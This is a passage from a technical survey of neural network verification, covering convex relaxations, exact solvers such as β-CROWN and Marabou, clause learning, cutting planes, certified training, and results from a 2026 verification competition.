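| With adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained with adversarial examples, at least 27 per cent of the test images were safe but could not be certified with the triangle relaxation. Choosing better slopes for the linear bounds would not have helped.

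Salman and colleagues also estimated the distance to the decision boundary for ten images from each of two datasets. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distance that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the distance the relaxations could prove. This is weaker evidence than the table, because PGD can overestimate the distance.

Salman and colleagues prove that attaching multipliers directly to the exact equations h = ReLU(z) gives a dual problem whose best bound is the same as that of the triangle relaxation. For fixed multipliers, the dual minimises an affine function of z and h for each neuron separately, and that function has the same minimum on the ReLU graph as on the triangle.

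### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

The triangle describes a neuron's output using only z, the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, instead relates the output to each input individually. It describes the smallest convex set that contains all pairs (u, ReLU(wᵀu + b)), where the input vector u ranges over a box.

The maximum of two numbers shows the difference. We can write max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + h with h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the square [0, 1]², the triangle gives h ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound reaches 3/2 at (1, 1), but the true maximum is 1. The joint set has two upper inequalities,

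h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ 1 − x₂,

and the triangle's upper line is their average. The inequality h ≤ 1 − x₂ alone gives x₂ + h ≤ 1, which is exact. For the margin function 5/4 − max(x₁, x₂), the triangle's lower bound is −1/4 and the answer is "unknown", while the joint set gives the true minimum, 1/4.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues can find the one that a given point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. A solver can start with triangles and add inequalities as needed. The team tested this with linear programming and with a backward pass that replaces some of the triangles' upper lines. The table gives the number of digit images proved safe, out of those classified correctly among the first 1,000, and the average time per image.

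| Method | 6 layers of 100 | 9 layers of 200 | Large convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass, triangles | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| Backward pass, new inequalities | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57.2 s) | 691 (16.3 s) |
| Linear programs, triangles | 201 (50.5 s) | 307 (2,824.7 s) | 743 (24.9 s) |
| Linear programs, new inequalities | 429 (136.7 s) | 528 (3,450.7 s) | 771 (102.0 s) |
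| Images that an attack could not break | 842 | 911 | 831 |

On six of the seven networks tested, the improved backward pass verified more images than linear programming with triangles, in much less time. The gap is smallest for the convolutional network in the table, which its developers had trained to have tight bounds.

These inequalities cannot improve the bound in the ramp example. Each neuron there has only one input, so the joint set is the triangle, and the bound is loose because the relaxation treats the two neurons separately. Multi-neuron relaxations address this by adding inequalities that involve several neurons at once. One of them, kPoly, verified 441, 506 and 736 images for the three networks in the table.

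Computing such inequalities for all neurons takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a few neurons, which they choose with rules that exact solvers already use to decide which neuron to split into cases. With this addition, the verifier Marabou answered 49 per cent more questions about digit classifiers and its running time fell by 17 per cent.

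### Another network for the same function

How loose a relaxation is depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. The ramp function has another formula,

f(x) = 5/8 − ReLU(1/2 − ReLU(x)).

On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds the inner ReLU to [0, 1], the outer one to [0, 1/2] and f to [1/8, 5/8]. These bounds are exact, although intervals are the weakest relaxation and even the best triangle relaxation does not give exact bounds for the original network.

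We can therefore ask whether a relaxation is exact for a given network, or whether it is exact for some network that computes the same function. The first question matters for verification because the network is already fixed, while the second matters for training, when we can still look for a network for which the relaxation is exact.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) studies which functions have a network whose bounds are exact on every box of inputs. With a single input, interval bounds are enough for every piecewise affine function that never decreases, such as the ramp, but not for |x|. The triangle relaxation is also enough for every convex piecewise affine function of one input. Relaxing all neurons of a layer together is enough for every piecewise affine function of one input.

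Baader and colleagues prove that even for the maximum of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), no finite ReLU network has exact triangle bounds on every box. They shrink the box until any network computing this maximum behaves like the formula x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

1. A finite network has finitely many cells. Some point on the line x₁ = x₂ therefore has a neighbourhood in which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. In a small enough box, even interval bounds show which neurons never switch.
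2. Sums and compositions of ReLUs that all switch at x₁ − x₂ = 0 simplify to an affine function plus a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This simplification never loosens the triangle bounds.
3. The simplified network must still equal the maximum, so it must be x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
4. On a square of side δ with its lower-left corner on the line, the triangle overestimates the maximum of this formula by δ/2. The original network's bounds are no tighter, so they are not exact either.

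The theorem rules out exact bounds, but close bounds are still possible. Baader and colleagues quote an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. However, such a network may have to be extremely wide.

### Relaxing whole layers together

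Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly, but Mao and colleagues prove that even the strongest relaxation that treats one layer at a time is not exact for every network. This relaxation uses the smallest convex set for all neurons of a layer together. For any bounded polyhedron X with more than one point and any number T, they construct a network whose lower bound is at least T below its true minimum on X.

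On X = [−1, 1], the construction starts with u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

F(u) = 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 1/2|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The minimum of F along this bent path is T. But the smallest convex set containing the path also contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint of its two ends, where F = 0. The inequalities for later layers cannot exclude this point, because those layers take the whole convex set as their input region. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0.

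Multiplying the output weights by a constant scales any error, so a large T is unremarkable in itself. But Mao and colleagues also construct, for any chosen factor, a network whose computed bounds span an interval wider than the true output range by that factor.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem either. If each group contains a fixed fraction of the network's layers, even 99 per cent, we can insert layers that copy u₁ and u₂ unchanged until no group includes both the bent path and F. The error can again be arbitrarily large. Only a relaxation of the entire network is always exact, and computing it is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues extend these results to common smooth activation functions and have formalised all their proofs in Lean.

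Two additions make the layer-by-layer relaxation exact. One is to split X into convex parts whose images remain convex after every layer, which is related to how exact solvers work. The other is to append a small network that computes

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M),

where y is the original output and m and M are its exact minimum and maximum on X. This leaves every real output unchanged. Relaxing the two ReLUs together shows that their difference lies between 0 and M − m, so the bounds are exactly m and M. A verifier cannot use this trick because it would need to know the answer first. It does prove that every piecewise affine function on a given X has some network that this relaxation bounds exactly.

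Mao and colleagues contrast this with the impossibility result for triangles, but the two results use different standards. Their network is exact on one chosen region, while Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. For one region, intervals are enough too. On [0, 1]², the maximum equals

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂))),

and interval arithmetic gives this network the exact bounds 0 and 1. The maximum still separates the methods under the stricter standard. Relaxing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) jointly over both inputs gives exact bounds on every box, which triangles cannot do for any network.

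### Training for tight bounds

Certified training, which Wong and Kolter used for their digit classifier, replaces the usual loss with one calculated from bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each training example. Training can reduce this loss by moving the decision boundary away from the examples or by finding weights that tighten the relaxation, for example by leaving fewer neurons unstable.

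Salman and colleagues' results show this effect. For the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, the triangle bound was less than three percentage points above the true share, and the exact solver finished every image. But this network misclassified 4.09 per cent of unaltered images, compared with 3.33 per cent for the network trained with adversarial examples. When they trained the same design for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it misclassified 39.22 per cent of unaltered images.

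Networks trained this way still lose much of their accuracy on photographs. Ladner and colleagues list recent examples, which α,β-CROWN checked with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the results for the standard seven-layer design.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images proved safe | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
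| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

A wider network for the first task correctly classified 85.37 per cent of unaltered images, but the verifier proved only 60.28 per cent safe and timed out on 14.33 per cent. Exact verification therefore remains difficult, even though certified training makes it easier.

Some of the reported loss of accuracy comes from poor tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) improved the code and settings for a five-layer network trained with interval bounds, which raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.16 to 98.19 per cent and its certified accuracy from 81.81 to 92.88 per cent. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best trade-offs between the two accuracies. They improved on most published results for small perturbations, but for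 perturbations of 8/255 they found little progress since the first interval-based methods. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which makes the published accuracies too high.

The most successful training methods use interval bounds, even though these are the loosest relaxation. Baader and colleagues cite research showing that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise. Recent methods soften the interval loss instead of tightening the relaxation. MTL-IBP averages the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples, and SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. SABR's loss is not a valid bound for the whole region, but this is harmless because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

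It is unclear how much of the remaining trade-off between accuracy and ease of certification is unavoidable. The approximation theorem for intervals suggests that sufficiently wide networks could be both accurate and easy to certify, but it gives no practical way to train them. Mao and colleagues propose training with multi-neuron relaxations, which can be exact where triangle relaxations cannot. They have not tested this, and tighter bounds may make training harder, as they did with triangle relaxations.

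## How do exact solvers avoid checking every activation pattern?

Exact solvers fix some neurons as on or off and leave the rest relaxed. If these choices are enough to prove f ≥ 0, one Farkas certificate covers every activation pattern that agrees with them. Otherwise, the solver picks another neuron and tries both cases. Mixed-integer programming, the simplex method with case splits, and branch and bound on propagated bounds all work this way. They differ in how they compute bounds and choose the next neuron.

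### A tree of partly fixed patterns

The solver builds a search tree, and at the root it relaxes every unstable neuron to its triangle. Each split on an unstable neuron creates two branches, one with z ≥ 0 and h = z, the other with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Every input in X belongs to at least one branch, so f is nonnegative on X if it is nonnegative on both. The solver closes a branch when it finds multipliers that prove either that f ≥ 0 in the branch's relaxed program or that the program has no solution. Otherwise, it splits the branch again.

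In the ramp example, the relaxed program has a minimum of −1/8 at the root. The table shows the result of each possible first split if the solver keeps the original range of every neuron.

| Neuron split | State | f on this branch | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | off | 1/8 + h₁ | 1/8 |
| second | on | 5/8 + h₁ − x | 5/8 |
| first | off | 1/8 − h₂ | −1/8 |
| first | on | 1/8 + x − h₂ | −1/8 |

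Splitting on the second neuron completes the proof. The certificates are

f = 1·h₁ + 1/8 (second neuron off) and f = 1·(h₁ − x) + 5/8 (second neuron on).

The certificates use only h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x, which hold whether the first neuron is on or off. Each certificate therefore covers two patterns, so two certificates replace the four in the pattern-by-pattern test.

Splitting on the first neuron alone leaves the lower bound on f at −1/8 in both branches, because both contain x = 0, where the line h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4 still allows h₂ = 1/4. The split helps if the solver also recomputes the second neuron's input range in each branch. For x ≤ 0, that input is at most −1/2, so h₂ = 0 and f = 1/8. For x ≥ 0, it lies in [−1/2, 1/2], so the upper line becomes h₂ ≤ x/2 and f ≥ 1/8 + x/2 ≥ 1/8.

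The savings can be much larger. A sum of 20 copies of the ramp example, each with its own input in [−1, 1], has 3²⁰ cells, about 3.5 billion. At the root, each copy contributes −1/8 to the bound, and splitting its second neuron raises this to 1/8 or 5/8. A branch closes after ten splits if all the split neurons are off, and sooner if some are on, so the finished tree has only 60 leaves. But the growth is still exponential, and 200 copies would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ leaves. Proving each copy nonnegative separately would take only 400 certificates, but a search that splits neurons one at a time on the whole sum cannot combine separate proofs.

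### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input range [L, U], the usual encoding adds one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − L(1 − δ) and h ≤ Uδ.

If δ = 1, the second and third inequalities force h = z. If δ = 0, the first and fourth force h = 0. This is called a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that often replaces −L and U.

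The solver first lets δ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear program. Eliminating δ from the last two inequalities gives h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L), the upper side of the triangle, so the relaxed encoding is the triangle relaxation with an extra variable. If the bound is still negative and some δ is fractional, the solver creates one branch with δ = 0 and another with δ = 1. In the ramp example, the solution of the linear program is x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1/4, which forces δ₂ = 1/2, while δ₁ can be 0. Branching on δ₂ splits the second neuron and finishes the proof.

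The range [L, U] matters because it determines the triangle. With the range [−100, 100] for the second neuron, the encoding is still correct, but the bound at the root falls from −1/8 to −49.625. Tight ranges also show that some neurons are stable, and these need no δ.

Like the triangle, the encoding can be loose when a neuron has several inputs, even with the tightest possible range. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues show in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that the error can grow with the number of inputs. For example, if h = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ) on [−1, 1]ⁿ with n even, the true output is 0 at any corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, but the relaxation allows n/2.

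They derive a formulation that is "ideal", meaning that δ is 0 or 1 at every corner of its relaxation. It still uses one δ per neuron, but it has 2^k inequalities for a neuron with k nonzero weights, according to *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022). The solver adds only the inequalities that its current solution violates, as with the joint relaxation of a neuron's inputs. On digit classifiers, a few rounds of adding inequalities this way reduced the solving time by orders of magnitude.

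An older ideal formulation avoids a long list of constraints by giving each neuron its own copy of its inputs. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this requires 89,384 continuous variables, compared with 984 for the big-M formulation.

### The simplex method with case splits

The simplex method solves a linear program by keeping all equations satisfied and repeatedly adjusting variables that are outside their bounds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends it to ReLUs. The algorithm represents each neuron by two variables, z and h, and does not at first require h = ReLU(z). Once every variable is within its bounds, it looks for a neuron that violates this condition and corrects it by changing z or h. This change may push other variables out of bounds, which the simplex method then corrects.

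Many searches for a counterexample can succeed without splitting into cases where a neuron is active or inactive. For example, suppose the solver must determine whether the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can be at least 1/2 for x in [0, 1]. Let z and h be a neuron's values before and after the ReLU. All variables start at 0. The algorithm raises the output to 1/2 by setting the first neuron's h to 1/2. That neuron's z is still 0, so the algorithm raises it to 1/2 to match, and the equations then give x = 1/2. The second neuron now has z = −1/2 and h = 0, which is consistent with the ReLU, so x = 1/2 is a solution.

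When no counterexample exists, repairs alone cannot prove this. Suppose we look for an input with f ≤ 0 in the ramp example, starting from the relaxed solution. The second neuron has z₂ = −1/2 but h₂ = 1/4. Raising z₂ to 1/4 moves x to 3/4, and the first neuron must then output 3/4, which makes f = 5/8. Bringing f back to 0 or below violates another neuron's ReLU constraint. Reluplex therefore splits a neuron after repairing it five times.

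Splits also tighten the bounds on other variables, which often fixes more neurons. On the 300-neuron aircraft-advisory networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. Proving one property for 41 of the 45 networks took about 1.5 million splits, an average of about 37,000 per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns in each. The other four networks timed out. Marabou, Reluplex's successor, uses the same approach and has since added many other techniques.

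### A multiplier for every split

Bound propagation can handle many more branches than linear programming in the same time, but the backward pass described earlier does not use constraints such as z ≥ 0, so it can fail to decide a branch even after fixing every neuron. In the ramp example, the branch with the first neuron off and the second on is empty, because it requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1/2. Bound propagation ignores these constraints and minimises f = 5/8 − x over all of [−1, 1]. The minimum is −3/8, so it returns "unknown" with no neuron left to split.

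β-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, solves this by giving every split constraint its own multiplier β ≥ 0. When the backward pass reaches a split neuron, it subtracts βz if the neuron is on and adds βz if it is off. Either change lowers the expression or leaves it unchanged on that branch, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The pass then continues as before.

If we split only the first neuron and look at the branch where it is off, the bound becomes

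f ≥ 1/8 − (x + 1)/4 + βx = (β − 1/4)x − 1/8.

Over [−1, 1], the right side is at least −1/8 − |β − 1/4|. Without the multiplier (β = 0), this bound is −3/8. Setting β = 1/4 raises it to −1/8, which is the exact minimum of the relaxed program on this branch. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the ranges fixed, the best slopes α and multipliers β always give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints.

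On the empty branch, let β₁ belong to x ≤ 0 and β₂ to x ≥ 1/2. The bound is the minimum over [−1, 1] of

5/8 − x + β₁x − β₂(x − 1/2).

Choosing β₁ = 1 + β₂ removes x and leaves 5/8 + β₂/2, which grows without limit as β₂ increases. β-CROWN detects an empty branch by its unbounded dual. Here, the value of 5/8 at β₂ = 0 is already enough to close the branch.

β-CROWN also recomputes the ranges of later neurons, with separate multipliers for these calculations. After we split the first neuron off, the second neuron's input is x − 1/2. Adding the constraint x ≤ 0 with multiplier 1 bounds it by −1/2, so the second neuron is now stable. In a large network, separate multipliers for every neuron would be too many to optimise, so Wang and colleagues share them within each layer. This weakens the ranges but keeps them valid.

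### Which neuron to split

The order of splits does not affect the answer but can greatly change the size of the search tree. Finding the neuron that leads to the smallest tree could take longer than the search itself, so verifiers use estimates to choose which neuron to split.

BaBSR, a common branching rule, uses the current bounds to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound on f, and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, runs bound propagation on both branches of each, and splits the neuron with the largest actual improvement. In the ramp example, if this trial keeps the original ranges, splitting the second neuron raises the bound in the worse branch from −1/8 to 1/8, while splitting the first leaves it at −1/8. If the trial recomputes the ranges, the two neurons tie.

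Wang and colleagues measured the effect of faster bounds separately from that of the branching rule. The table shows averages over 100 questions about a small photograph classifier, each with a one-hour limit. The linear-programming results came from an earlier publication and were obtained on CPUs, while β-CROWN ran on a GPU.

| Bounds | Branching rule | Time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
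| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same rule, β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches in a tenth of the time. The better rule then cut both branches and time by about half or more. On a deeper network, FSB reduced the average number of branches from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. When a GPU can process many branches at once, exploring fewer of them does not always save much time.

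### Learning from closed branches

When a branch closes, its Farkas certificate also shows which splits the proof used. If every constraint added by a split has multiplier zero, the proof still holds without that split. The search can then close other branches that share the remaining splits.

Suppose we split the ramp example on the first neuron and keep the original ranges. In the branch where that neuron is off, we then split on the second neuron.

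1. With both neurons off, the certificate is f = h₁ + 1/8. It needs the second neuron to be off, since it replaces h₂ by 0, but h₁ ≥ 0 holds anyway. So every counterexample must have the second neuron on.
2. With the first off and the second on, the certificate f = (h₁ − x) + 5/8 again does not use the first split. So every counterexample must have the second neuron off.

No counterexample can satisfy both conditions, so learning lets the solver stop without examining the branch where the first neuron is on, even though its first split was a poor choice.

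Such statements are called conflict clauses. A clause lists the splits that a certificate used and requires at least one of them to be reversed. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, states the rule for any set of fixed neurons whose constraints have an infeasibility certificate. A clause can also fix neurons without a split. If it requires neuron 3 to be on or neuron 7 to be off, then neuron 7 must be off on every branch where neuron 3 is off.

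How useful a clause is depends on which multipliers the solver finds. In step 2, we could also have written f = h₁ + (−x) + 5/8, using x ≤ 0 from the first split. This proves the same bound, but the clause is now "first neuron on or second neuron off", which rules out only the branch that has just closed.

Reluplex used an early form of this idea. If it finds a contradiction after eight nested splits that the fifth had already caused, it can undo the last three at once. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) proposed generating clauses from Farkas multipliers as future work. *DeepCDCL* (2024) added clause learning to Marabou without using Farkas multipliers. It runs a linear programming solver in a separate thread to search for smaller sets of conflicting splits.

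In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) read the clauses directly from the certificates. Their verifier combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of clauses. The SAT solver chooses which neurons are on and off, and Marabou checks whether linear constraints allow that choice. When Marabou finds a contradiction, the algorithm examines each bound with a nonzero coefficient in the certificate. If a split produced the bound, the algorithm adds the opposite of that split to the clause. If the bound came from an earlier deduction, the algorithm examines the proof of that deduction in the same way.

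The second step is necessary because recomputed ranges also depend on splits. In the ramp example, if we split on the first neuron, take the off case and recompute the ranges, the second neuron becomes stable and f = 1/8. The certificate uses only h₂ = 0 directly, but h₂ = 0 follows from the split's constraint x ≤ 0, so the correct clause is "first neuron on". Isac and colleagues also remove unnecessary deductions before building the clause, which tends to make it shorter. Each clause has its own proof, which an independent program can check.

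Clauses can also carry over from one question to the next. If no counterexample in X has a particular combination of neurons on and off, then none in a smaller region inside X has it either. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses this for tasks that involve many related questions about the same network, such as finding the largest safe radius around an image. Clauses learned at one radius are valid at every smaller radius, but not at larger ones. Reusing clauses in this and two other tasks made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster.

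### Cutting planes

A clause can prune a branch only after the search has fixed enough of its neurons. If we write it as a linear inequality in the δ variables, it can also improve bounds before that. Suppose a branch closes with neurons 1 and 3 both off. Then at least one of them must be on in any counterexample, so

δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

This is a cutting plane, or cut: an inequality that removes points from the relaxation without removing any counterexample. It rules out fractional solutions such as δ₁ = δ₃ = 1/4 even where the search has split neither neuron. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, add a cut of this kind for closed branches. If P is the set of neurons fixed on and N the set fixed off, the cut is

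Σ δᵢ over P − Σ δᵢ over N ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

A cut from a long branch is weak because it involves many neurons. BICCOS scores each split by its influence and drops those that seem unnecessary, provided the remaining splits still close the branch. It also builds many shallow trees before the main search to find cuts that involve few neurons early.

Cuts can also come from sources other than closed branches, and they can involve variables besides δ. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which accepts any linear inequality in z, h and δ and gives it a multiplier in the backward pass. One such cut is h₂ ≤ h₁, the inequality from the joint relaxation that settles the ramp example without splits.

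Some valid cuts don't tighten the bound. The second neuron is never on while the first is off, so δ₂ ≤ δ₁ is also a valid cut. But the relaxed solution x = 0, h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1/4 satisfies it with δ₁ = δ₂ = 1/2, so the bound stays at −1/8.

GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver, which may run out of time on large networks before it produces any. BICCOS avoids this because its cuts come from the search itself. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN uses both methods along with β-CROWN and, for smaller networks, also uses a mixed-integer program with ranges from α-CROWN.

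### Splitting the input region

A solver can also split X itself, usually by halving a box along one coordinate. This works well for networks with few inputs, because smaller boxes give smaller ranges and leave fewer neurons unstable. But it may never finish if the decision boundary touches X.

The function f(x) = 1 − max(x₁, x₂), with the maximum written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has a minimum of 0 on the unit square. However often we halve the coordinate ranges, some box has its upper right corner at (1, 1). If that box is a square of side s, the triangle relaxation overestimates the ReLU by up to s/2, which gives only f ≥ −s/2. This bound approaches 0 as the box shrinks but never reaches it. Splitting the neuron instead gives the exact minimum of 0 in both branches, because f = 1 − x₂ when the neuron is on and f = 1 − x₁ when it is off.

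Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, get the same effect by dividing the inputs along a slanted hyperplane, here x₁ = x₂. Their tool, DCut, propagates linear lower and upper bounds on each neuron in terms of the inputs. It then chooses an unstable neuron and makes up to three subproblems:

- the lower bound is at least 0, so the neuron is on;
- the upper bound is at most 0, so it is off;
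- the lower bound is at most 0 and the upper bound at least 0, so its state is still unknown.

For a first-layer neuron, the two bounds coincide and the third case is just the dividing hyperplane. In later layers the true boundary can bend, so a single hyperplane cannot always separate active from inactive inputs exactly. DCut changes coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the new cut, and runs bound propagation in both the original and the new coordinates.

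On the aircraft-advisory networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which halves input ranges, in 93.53 per cent of cases. For one network and property, DCut solved 64 subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only 11.58 per cent of cases, because it solves linear programs to find the new input bounds. The third kind of subproblem may also keep producing more like itself, so the search is not always guaranteed to terminate.

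### Why the search ends, and what a timeout means

Splitting on neurons is guaranteed to finish with an exact answer. Each split fixes one unstable neuron, so if k neurons are unstable at the root, no branch has more than k splits and the tree has at most 2^k leaves. Once every neuron on a branch is fixed, the linear program contains no relaxation and tests a single activation pattern exactly. Cuts and clauses preserve this guarantee because they never exclude a counterexample.

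The argument depends on the solver finding the best multipliers for every fully fixed pattern. β-CROWN searches for them with gradient steps, which may stop slightly short of the optimum. This shortfall does not matter if the minimum on the branch is well above zero. If the minimum is zero or very close to it, the computed bound may remain negative, and the verifier then needs a linear programming solver to decide the case.

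If the solver runs out of time with branches still open, the sign of f on X remains undecided. A counterexample isn't necessarily likely, because the open branches may all be safe but have loose bounds. The number of open branches is also a poor guide to the remaining time, since one branch might close after the next split or lead to millions more. The smallest lower bound over all the leaves is still a valid lower bound on f over X, and Wang and colleagues use this bound when they stop β-CROWN early to run it as an incomplete method.

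## How do exact and incomplete methods compare in measured performance?

Exact verifiers settle many more questions than incomplete ones, mostly because they find more proofs. In the 2026 verification competition, a simple tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but 27 per cent as many proofs. α,β-CROWN also starts with an attack and a bound, and splits the problem into cases only if these fail, so in practice the choice is mainly whether to continue after the first bound.

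### What a fair comparison needs

The running times of two verifiers are comparable only if both were run on the same network and region, with the same time limit and on hardware of similar cost. The timings for min-max classifiers, for example, are not comparable because each method was timed on a different network.

Results should also give separate counts of proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases. On the competition's sentence classifiers, the simple tool settled 823 of 1,080 questions (76 per cent), but 662 of those answers were counterexamples. It proved only 161 of the 418 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

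Average times can also mislead, because they often cover only the questions a tool solved, so a tool that fails on all the hard ones looks fast. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the verifier Marabou had 1,800 seconds for each of 500 questions about digit classifiers. It solved 183 with the branching rule BaBSR, averaging 100.5 seconds each, but only 130 with a rule called pseudo-impact, averaging 14.9 seconds each.

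### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition nearly meets these conditions. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. Every tool had the same time limit on a given question, such as 20 seconds for a sentence classifier or 116 seconds for an aircraft-advisory network. Each team chose one of three equally priced cloud machines, two with a GPU and one with 64 processor cores instead. The eight highest-ranked tools all used a GPU. Teams also chose their own settings, so the results partly reflect tuning.

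A correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one −150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Without this rescaling, a third of the winner's points would have come from the sentence classifiers alone.

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong | No answer |
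|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

The first four tools all combine some form of bound propagation with splitting. Vibecheck's team built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It uses many of the methods described so far, including optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

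NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of the penalty for wrong answers. On the sentence classifiers, it gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, and the penalty reduced its score there to zero. If it had returned "unknown" on those 86, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

α,β-CROWN scored below 100 on only three of the 24 benchmarks, and all three were among the seven that its own team had proposed. This suggests that the team's proposals did not favour its tool.

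A tool can score highly without proving anything. SobolBox samples the network, refines the most extreme outputs with an optimiser, and reports "proved" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still scored 100 on a benchmark of two-input networks, with 20 such "proofs". On a benchmark of image transformers, the tool ACT reported "proved" for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so all 200 answers count as correct. They may well be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

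### Where the leading tools still differ

The next table gives proofs plus counterexamples for six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 5 | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44 |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | 2–100 | 100 | 50 + 50 | 50 + 50 | 39 + 50 | 50 + 50 |
| Lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 20 + 12 | 20 + 12 | 20 + 12 | 20 + 12 |
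| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 200 | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 75 + 35 | 100 + 36 |
| VGG-16 classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 18 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 15 + 0 | 15 + 0 |
| Certified training | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 6 + 10 | 16 + 4 |

The first three benchmarks no longer distinguish between the best tools. Verifying the aircraft networks originally took from seconds to days, but α,β-CROWN now completes many of these proofs in about two seconds. The lattice networks belong to the family on which α,β-CROWN settled only 153 of 240 questions in a 2021 test by Ferlez and colleagues.

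The 3SAT benchmark turns random logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer, much as in the hardness proof of Sälzer and Lange. Three of the four tools in the table solved every instance. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how solving time grows in the worst case. The benchmark's formulas have at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern SAT solver.

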